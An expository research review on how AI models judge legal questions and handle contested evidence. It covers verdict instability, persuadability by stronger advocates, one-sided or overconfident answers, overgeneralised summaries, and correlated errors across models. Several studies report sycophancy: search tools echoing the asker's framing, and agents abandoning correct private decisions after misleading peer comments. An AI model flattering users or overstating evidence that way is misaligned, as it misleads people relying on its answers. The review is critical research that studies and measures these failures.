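Arbel and Hoffman also reanalyse an experiment by Jonathan Choi, one of the leading critics of using models to interpret law. Choi took five contract disputes from hard-fought appeals, had an AI model reword each one 2,000 times, and recorded how other models' judgements changed. In their reanalysis, GPT-4.1 reversed its verdict in no more than 3% of the rewordings for two of the disputes and no more than 9% for a third. For the other two, it reversed its verdict between roughly 30% and 50% of the time, depending on how Arbel and Hoffman interpreted Choi's figures.

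Their claim that models vary less than people is weaker. In another part of Choi's study, where people and models judged the ordinary meaning of words, the models came about as close to the average human answer as individual people did. The typical person was 21 to 23 points away from that average, while GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 24.1.

The comparison also mixes up two kinds of inconsistency. Those figures measure how far one respondent is from the crowd, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often a model reverses its own answer when asked again. Two judges who disagree may each stick to their own answer every time they are asked. Still, Arbel and Hoffman are right that a litigant can draw a lenient or strict judge by luck, and that a model's inconsistency is much easier to measure than a judge's because the model can be run repeatedly.

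### Precedent against sympathy

In some experiments, judges and models have decided the same case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with law students. It used a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

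The real tribunal had given conflicting answers, and each participant received only one of them, as persuasive rather than binding precedent. The experimenters also varied whether the defendant expressed regret and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences shouldn't have affected the answer to the legal question.

OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. These are the approximate shares of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

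| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o, like the students, applied precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. The conclusion about sympathy fits the table. But GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal, so it followed precedent only to a limited extent. Posner and Saran suspect that it was biased towards upholding the lower court. The judges' results should also be read with caution, because they differed sharply from GPT-4o's in only one of the four versions, and with only 31 judges split among the versions, each group was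 very small.

The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which may be why GPT-4o was bad at predicting their votes. When Posner and Saran asked it how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 of them (about 70%) would uphold the conviction in every version of the case, while the real figure ranged from 40% to 100%. A model trained on published opinions has learned mostly from the reasons judges give, which may differ from what influenced their decisions.

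GPT-4o's approach was also hard to change. Posner and Saran told it to follow legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules to policy and morality. In the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, it still upheld the conviction and used policy arguments to defend the rule.

They repeated the experiment with other models and settings, and the results of 12 of the 14 runs were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro's rates still differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, and from the judges' by about 60. Sympathy did affect some models' decisions, possibly because those models could process the full documents, while GPT-4o had to use summaries.

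Posner and Saran think GPT-4o was not a better judge than the human judges, since that would imply that students are better judges too. But students could well do better on a narrow question where the main temptation is to feel sorry for someone, and still be much worse at the rest of the job. A stronger argument for the judges is that the precedent did not bind them, so those who departed from it may have had good legal reasons.

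In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a car-accident dispute that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. The injured passenger's pain and suffering was worth $750,000. Kansas law capped the award at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest were set in South Dakota, whose courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

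GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. The judges seemed reluctant to limit an injured person's compensation. Only 31% applied the cap, compared with the 46% who would have if every judge had given the intended answer.

In Wyoming, a judge who applied the wrong state's law broke a clear rule. South Dakota's standard is looser, and Posner and Saran aren't certain that it requires the law of the shared home state, so some of the judges' "errors" there may have been legitimate uses of discretion. If so, GPT-5's 100 identical results under that standard are impressive as rule-following but hide that discretion, much as the models' near-uniform numbers in Patel and colleagues' study of what is "reasonable" did.

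### The better advocate usually wins

In real disputes, each side tries to persuade the judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the quality of the advocacy affects a model's verdict. They used 15 split decisions, five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection and ten from England and Wales and from Ireland. Four models of varying ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of every case.

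They then tested 20 judges, which were different models or the same model with different amounts of reasoning. A judge saw the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Because each advocate argued for either side at random, the merits of the cases should balance out. A judge that was indifferent to the quality of the advocacy would let each advocate win about half the time. For any pair of advocates, the persuadability score measures the distance from that:

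p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of contests each advocate won, and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. If it wins all 100, the score is 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the more persuasive advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. With about 100 contests per pair, luck alone would produce an average score of around 0.04, because the formula counts a gap in either direction. The lowest scores are therefore less meaningful than they look, but the effect was statistically significant for every judge.

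The stronger advocate's advantage was much larger when the advocates were badly matched. In the most lopsided pairings, the stronger advocate won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and about 90% before the most persuadable, a DeepSeek chat model. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, it won between 66% and 79% of the time. GPT-4o was usually the weak advocate and GPT-5.1 the strong one, so a litigant who drafted a brief with an older model could be at a serious disadvantage before an AI judge.

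Some persuadability is desirable. Both sides have a right to a hearing, which would be pointless if arguments never changed the judge's mind. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a low persuadability score can be a bad sign. A model could score low because it thinks independently, or because it can't tell a good argument from a poor one and chooses whichever came first. Their further tests suggest the second explanation is true of some models.

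To decide whether 79% is too high, we would need to know how often the better lawyer wins before human judges in the same cases, and why the stronger advocates won. In half of the trials, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones find the best points. The judges' scores mostly changed little, so the stronger advocates may have won partly through presentation, which is a worse reason to win than spotting a point the other side missed.

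### Is instability a defect or a sign that the question is open?

A Virginia judge, James Shull, settled a difficult child custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare Shull to unstable models, which can give different answers to the same question, and the comparison is a good one for any model that decides cases. Perhaps either parent would have been a reasonable choice, but both were entitled to a decision made for a reason. If a model can write a sound opinion for either side, and how a server rounded a number determines which one it writes, the reasons in the opinion are not why the model reached that result.

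When an appeal court chooses how to read an unclear rule, its decision guides later cases. An unstable model can answer the same question differently each time, so two people with identical disputes can get opposite results. Hart's view that judges must choose when a rule is unclear therefore doesn't justify the model's instability. A party can also keep rerunning a question in private until the model gives a favorable answer, then show the court only that answer.

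Running the model many times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve this for the closest questions. If a model favours one side 55% of the time, the majority of 21 runs will still favour the other side about a third of the time.

Variation can be useful to someone who wants advice. The expert who read the conflicting answers found sound analysis on both sides, so a lawyer who reads one from each side gets something like a majority opinion and a dissent. There is also some evidence that answers vary more on harder questions. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o was almost unanimous when the precedent supported the lower court's decision, and split when the two conflicted. In Choi's experiment, GPT-4.1's answers barely varied on some disputes and were split almost evenly on others.

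But the 500-question study gives little support to the idea that instability reliably detects open questions. If the difficulty of a question caused the conflicting answers, different models should have given conflicting answers on the same questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, when about 11 or 12 would be expected by chance. The correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18, so one model's instability on a question barely helps predict another's. Most of the instability was specific to the model. The insurance study shows another source of variation unrelated to the law, which is that many of its models handled negative questions badly.

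Consistent answers are even less informative. All 500 questions had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude 3.5 named the same winner all 20 times on 447 of them. A lawyer who took its consistency as a sign of settled law would have been wrong about all 447. This problem will probably get worse as developers make models more stable, because they will waver less often on questions that are still just as open.

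Conflicting answers are therefore worth following up, especially if the model gives different legal reasons each time and the conflict persists when the user rewords the question. To find out how reliable a warning instability is, researchers would need to run the same procedure on unanimous decisions, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not do. If models contradicted themselves just as often on those, their instability would come from the models and would not be evidence that the law is unsettled.

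## Do models present contested questions as settled?

Models often make contested questions look more settled than they are, usually by leaving out one side or overstating what a study found. They can also state or imply that experts or courts agree when they do not. Researchers have measured omission and overstatement directly but have hardly tested for this third error on open questions. The opposite error, treating a settled question as open, seems less common, though the evidence comes from small, older models.

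### One-sided answers from search tools

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) tested nine public AI tools on 303 questions (the published results list eleven, counting different modes separately). Some were search engines that write a short answer from a few web pages, and others were "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. Specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied 135 of the questions. The other 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. The researchers took the answers from the tools' public websites in 2025, so they saw what ordinary users would have seen.

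A language model then split each answer to a debate question into statements and marked each statement as for, against or neutral towards the position in the question. An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statements for the position or none against it. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it also got the top score on a five-point scale for confident language.

| Tool | Type | One-sided | One-sided and strongly confident |
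|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Search | 48.7% | 29.5% |
| You.com | Search | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | Search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity | Search | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | Search | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| You.com ARI | Deep research | 0.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | Deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com | Deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity | Deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini | Deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
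| Copilot Think Deeper | Deep research | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Apart from You.com's ARI agent, the deep research tools gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the debate questions, but fewer than 20% of their answers were both one-sided and strongly confident. ARI is an odd exception that the paper doesn't explain or include in this range. The contrast with search tools is clearest at Perplexity, whose search tool used strongly confident language in about 98% of its one-sided answers, compared with about 9% for its deep research tool. The research agents' more cautious language is an improvement, but someone who reads a one-sided report still won't learn what the opponents say.

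The standard for a balanced answer was low. A report with 39 statements for a ban and one against it would have passed. GPT-5's research reports averaged about 142 statements, yet more than half of those on debate questions failed.

Some of this may come from errors in the marking. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the language model's judgements with people's on how confident an answer sounded (a correlation of 0.72) and on whether a source supported a statement (0.62). They report no comparison for sorting statements by side, the step that determines whether an answer counts as one-sided.

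They also found many statements that none of the tool's listed sources supported, from 12.5% of the relevant statements for GPT-5's deep research to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures look less reliable, because for three of the seven tools in that set of results, the share of statements that were relevant and the share that were unsupported add up to exactly 100%. The two shares have different denominators, so there is no reason for them to add up to 100%.

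### Taking a side or following the asker

Many of the debate questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A person who asks this is requesting reasons for one side, so a tool that gives only those reasons has answered the question. The one-sidedness measure therefore partly reflects how readily a tool goes along with the asker.

In one example from the paper, the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research tool why we should ban bottled water, and it mostly gave reasons for a ban. When they asked why we should not, it mostly gave reasons against one. A tool that presented the question as settled would have favoured the same side both times.

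Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic and worry that it creates echo chambers. Their worry is reasonable, because people often don't notice that their wording has shaped the answer. Steven Schwartz got his invented cases in *Mata* after telling ChatGPT to argue for his side. But the measure would also count a useful reply as a failure when a debater asks for the best case for a ban. A fairer test would add a neutral version of each question, such as "Should we ban bottled water?", and check whether the answer still gave only one side.

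Whether a model presents a contested question as settled depends on the task as well as the wording. *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, a 2025 study of questions without a consensus, found that models gave balanced and varied replies when asked for an answer, but that the same kind of model took definite positions when acting as a judge. The models defaulted to "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, although the results are mixed. A balanced chatbot answer is therefore weak evidence that the same model will stay balanced when someone uses it to grade or decide.

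### Inconclusive medical evidence

Whether to ban bottled water depends partly on values. In medicine, researchers can more easily check whether a model has overstated the evidence, because they can compare its answer with what specialists concluded from the same trials. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies on a question. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into a benchmark of 284 questions called MedEvidence.

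Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind the review's conclusion, as full texts where these were freely available and abstracts otherwise. The models could choose between five answers:

- higher
- lower
- no difference
- insufficient data, if the reviewers had found no study with enough data to analyse
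- uncertain effect, if the reviewers had analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion

DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. The models were most accurate when a treatment raised or lowered the outcome. They were slightly less accurate when the right answer was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect", where all of them did poorly. Even the better models seldom chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference".

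One question was about schools during the Covid pandemic. A trial had compared ten days of self-isolation with daily testing for pupils and staff who had been near an infected person. The rate of infections with symptoms was 0.96 times as high with testing (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22), so the result was compatible with anything from 25% fewer of these infections to 22% more. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but the Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was so wide and many staff had no test results. DeepSeek had also used a figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. None of the 24 models got this question right.

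This confuses "no proven benefit" with "proven to have no benefit", and a doctor who relied on the answer might wrongly stop looking for better evidence. But the benchmark's answer key also blurs the distinction a little. When a review reported "no significant difference", the researchers recorded the answer as "no difference", although a small trial can fail to detect even a large difference. Some models may therefore have lost marks for a reasonable reading. DeepSeek also made the opposite mistake on a question about surgical drains. It called the effect uncertain because two trials seemed to conflict, but the reviewers had pooled the data and found no significant difference.

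Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. They found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. However, they used DeepSeek V3 to decide which studies agreed, counting a study as agreeing if the model reached the right answer from that study alone, so a large gap for that model was almost guaranteed. Their better evidence is that accuracy also rose with the reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence was. Telling the models to grade each study's design did not remove this pattern, and it cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

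All of these models are now old, but slightly later results also suggest that models rate evidence poorly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini each correctly classified the quality of a review's evidence at most 39% of the time. The problem may lie partly in what models report. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that researchers could recover the strength of the evidence from a model's internal activity but not from the grade it stated.

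In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), four more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave unsafely overconfident replies to 49% of 1,200 clinical prompts. Adding an instruction about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced this to 25%, though the size of the reduction depended on which model graded the replies. Some of the cases also lacked details such as a test result, which is a different problem from trials that disagree.

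### Summaries that go beyond the study

A model's summary of a single study can also sound more conclusive than the study itself. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

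They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on who or what the researchers studied, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the 26 weeks.

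Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Between 65 and 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries did, depending on the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20 to get an overgeneralisation rate of 45% to 60%. The rate was 26% to 67% for DeepSeek and 56% to 73% for Llama 3.3. The three Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%, and none differed significantly from the originals, so the problem is not inherent in the technology.

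Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, producing 24 broad summaries with that instruction and 31 without it. Lowering the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to zero cut the odds by 76%, but most chatbot users cannot change this setting.

The specialists who summarized the same full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch* did much better than the models. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the originals, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in theirs. A university press office might have done worse than *Journal Watch*, since it has more reason to exaggerate.

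These figures measure wording, and broader wording is not always false. One abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats of one type, and ChatGPT changed this to "does not significantly increase". The change counts as broadening, though few readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee showed that models often remove limits the original researchers had set, but did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. The dulaglutide summary shows how removing those limits can matter to a patient.

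One possible cause is that models give general claims too much weight. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions and general statements more highly than laypeople or experts did.

### Making new research sound old

Some of the best current models also overstate how much earlier research has covered. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested this with 40 questions from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept the models from finding them in searches. Each model gave an ordinary answer to a researcher who wanted to know whether the question was new. Then, in a separate session with the same sources, it had to answer yes or no when asked whether anyone had studied the question.

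GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The gap between these two rates was at least 30 percentage points for all six leading systems. But when someone had already studied a question, the systems plainly acknowledged the earlier study in 88% to 100% of their answers.

One question was whether a model can use a few of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In a separate judgement, it answered no and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%. The paper it cited tested different situations and used a much longer history of each person's choices.

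Most of these answers claimed that related work had done much of what the question asked, not that anyone had answered it. That is defensible up to a point, since new research usually builds on old, but the models often overstated how much the related work covered. They described a cited paper as a near match 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 matches. This is a mild form of misused authority, because the papers are real but cover less than the answers imply.

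More capable models judged the questions more accurately, but their answers differed more from their judgements. Across 22 models, the correlation between capability and the size of this gap was 0.81. Zyskind largely fixed the problem by building each answer from the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers. This raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

Some questions are open because no one has studied them, while others, such as those about cranberry juice, are disputed because many studies have produced mixed results. Zyskind's experiment therefore gives little indication of how the same models would describe a dispute between experts.

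### Flattening the spread of opinion

When a question turns on values, an honest answer may have to describe how people's views differ. In the study by Patel and colleagues, models' answers about what is "reasonable" varied much less than people's. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) compared models with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens, and found the same pattern in political opinions.

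The researchers divided the survey's respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They told GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each group, such as a Hispanic Catholic man with a graduate degree. The questions were about when the law should allow abortion and what to do about unauthorised immigrants. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each option, rather than collecting repeated answers.

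In 40% of the survey's groups, more than 95% of respondents chose the same option on abortion. Answers from GPT-4 and the largest Llama were that uniform for 80% of the groups. On immigration, respondents' answers were that uniform in 30% of the groups, compared with close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas.

The real gap is probably wider. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group, and some groups must have been far smaller. A group with one respondent is always unanimous, which pushes up the survey's figures.

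Li and colleagues suggest that training to make accurate predictions causes this flattening. Suppose 60% of a group holds one view and 40% holds another. A model that always gives the majority view will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that gives each view as often as the group holds it will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the more representative model looks less accurate.

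The majority view that the models reported also shifted with the amount of detail in the prompt. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, GPT-4's main answer was that a woman should always be able to get an abortion. When the prompt gave all four characteristics and the researchers combined the groups, the main answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a real survey, dividing the respondents into smaller groups cannot change the total.

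These are old models, and the task was to play one person and reply with a number. A current model might do better if simply asked how Americans are divided on abortion.

### Claims that experts agree

None of these studies counted how often a model states that experts agree when they are divided. *DeepTRACE* measured whether an answer mentioned the other side, while MedEvidence and the study of summaries measured whether a claim went beyond its evidence. A model can fail either test without mentioning experts. It can also mention both sides and then wrongly describe one as the consensus.

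There are hints that models present contested questions as settled. In the study of general statements, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its high ratings by citing established knowledge, related findings or consensus. Some of those claims of consensus may have been correct, and the published excerpts of reasoning are not enough to determine how many were wrong.

To test whether a model claims a false consensus, researchers need to know what experts think, for example from a survey of specialists. In law, they can sometimes read the rulings instead. A statement in January 2026 that state courts agreed on section 766A would have been false, because Oklahoma had accepted the claim and Wyoming had rejected it.

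### False balance on settled questions

A model that always added an opposing view would score well on *DeepTRACE*'s measure, but it would mislead people about settled matters. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Lexis+ AI made a legal version of this error when it set two older trial court rulings against the Eleventh Circuit's controlling decision.

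*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a pair of measures that would catch both problems:

coverage = defensible views in the answer / all defensible views

validity = defensible views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose specialists consider four views of a question defensible, and a model gives three of them along with three fringe theories. Its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. One-sided answers have low coverage, and answers with false balance have low validity. Both measures require somebody to decide which views are defensible, and on an open question that may itself be in dispute.

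*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested models for false balance on questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The user's message either gave no opinion or expressed concern, mild doubt or strong doubt. Scores for false balance stayed close to zero at every level. If the models simply told people what they wanted to hear, they should have retreated from the scientific consensus as the doubt grew.

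Llama 3.1 8B even became more insistent. On climate change, its use of phrases asserting a consensus roughly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical. This measure is close to a direct count of claims that experts agree, but it covers questions on which they do agree. Mistral 7B hardly changed, possibly because its processing barely reflected the user's doubt. Cheon could tell from the internal activity of Llama and of the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, but could do so only 72% of the time with Mistral.

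The results were less reassuring on vaccines, where Llama's rebuttals of common myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. In longer conversations about climate change, where the user's doubt grew over five turns, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. All three models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, so these results are a poor guide to how often current systems give false balance.

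## What does agreement between models show?

Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in January 2026 someone had asked three chatbots whether Nebraska recognises a claim under section 766A, and all three had said yes because they misread the long quotation of the section in *Pettit*. That person might have taken the matching answers for a consensus, although they all came from the same misreading.

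### Why errors have to be independent

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of voters can be more reliable than any one of them. His result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, requires each voter to be right more than half the time. It also requires their errors to be independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to make the same one.

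Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If p is each voter's chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³ = 3 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.216 = 64.8%

If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, and the second and third votes add nothing.

The gap is wider for a user who already has three matching answers. Three independent voters of this quality all agree only 28% of the time, and when they do, they are right 77% of the time. Voters who always agree are right only 60% of the time. The user can't tell from the answers which kind of voters gave them.

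Voting also reduces accuracy when the voters are usually wrong. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Voters can easily be wrong this often on an open question whose most plausible answer is false, as with the heart-rhythm drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s.

Real models fall between full independence and perfect agreement. A standard formula converts k votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

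effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports a real case that almost exactly matches the worked example. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave daily Buy or Sell calls on large US stocks between February and November 2026. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time over roughly the following month, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which made the three models worth 1.03 independent votes. The correlation was this high mainly because at least 95% of the calls on which all three took a position were unanimous Buys, and three Buys on the same stock are either all right or all wrong. The study covered one market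 in one year, so errors may well overlap less on other subjects.

### How often models share mistakes

Two accurate models will mostly agree because both are right, so how often they agree is a poor measure of shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

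Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, since two good models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

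Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel matched the reference answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

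People had also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" were readings that a sizeable minority of people shared. But human disagreement doesn't fully explain the result, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

In law, too, the models asked about split appeal decisions agreed with one another more often than with the courts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%.

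All 15 models missed five of the questions. On two of these, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the errors resemble those of the models that picked the nearest holding when none of those listed was correct. A third was about when the criminal law begins to protect life, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the failure to contested doctrine. If scholars dispute the point, the mismatch between the models' answers and the answer key doesn't show that either is wrong.

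### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

A question with many defensible answers should in principle produce a range of replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 such prompts from real chatbot conversations, most of them requests for creative writing. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail, with 50 answers per model to each prompt. Software then scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, with 1 as the most similar.

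Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is close to zero. But two answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, length and style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

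The river appeared in 90% of the original time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues examined and in 80% of those they collected from newer models. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows whether people's metaphors would vary more.

A metaphor also makes no claim that could be false, so these results provide little evidence on whether models converge on wrong answers to open questions. They do suggest that a second model asked for alternatives may repeat the first model's ideas. Asking for something less obvious helped somewhat. It reduced the most common idea's share of the answers that fitted a single idea from 48% to about 35%, but it did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

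### Groups that agree on what their members had rejected

So far the models have answered separately. Developers also build systems in which several agents see one another's comments before deciding, and this can create agreement that wasn't there before. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with 480 workplace scenarios on subjects such as hiring and financial compliance. In each scenario, four copies of a model each had to approve the case, block it or send it for review. The facts supported one of these decisions.

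Each agent first decided alone. It then saw comments attributed to its peers, which hinted at a particular wrong decision without stating a vote, and decided again. It also had to guess what the group privately thought. Finally, it saw the others' original private decisions and decided once more.

A case counted as a collective failure if at least three of the four agents were right in private but no more than one was right after the comments. In a stricter measure, at least three agents also had to move to the decision that the comments hinted at. The table gives results for six of the nine models.

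| Model | Right in private | Right after comments | Collective failure | Three or more moved to the hinted decision | Right after seeing private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 9.2% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 15.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 56.1% |
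| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 20.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 39.4% | 77.1% |

The stricter measure comes closer to measuring false consensus, because a group can also fail when its agents end on different decisions. For Qwen2.5 32B, three agents ended on the hinted decision in fewer than half of the failures.

Depending on the model, between 56% and 77% of the agents' guesses about the group differed from what most of the other agents had privately decided. Sheshanarayana and colleagues caution that the experiment can't show that the agents followed an imagined majority. The comments may have persuaded the agents directly, and seeing the private decisions gave them useful information as well as correcting their guesses. The researchers also wrote the comments in advance to be misleading, so the rates don't show how often agents mislead one another in ordinary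 discussion.

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model play different medical specialists. Each copy answered a medical exam question alone, read a summary of all three analyses, and then answered again. When only one copy had the right answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, it switched to the wrong answer 59% to 72% of the time.

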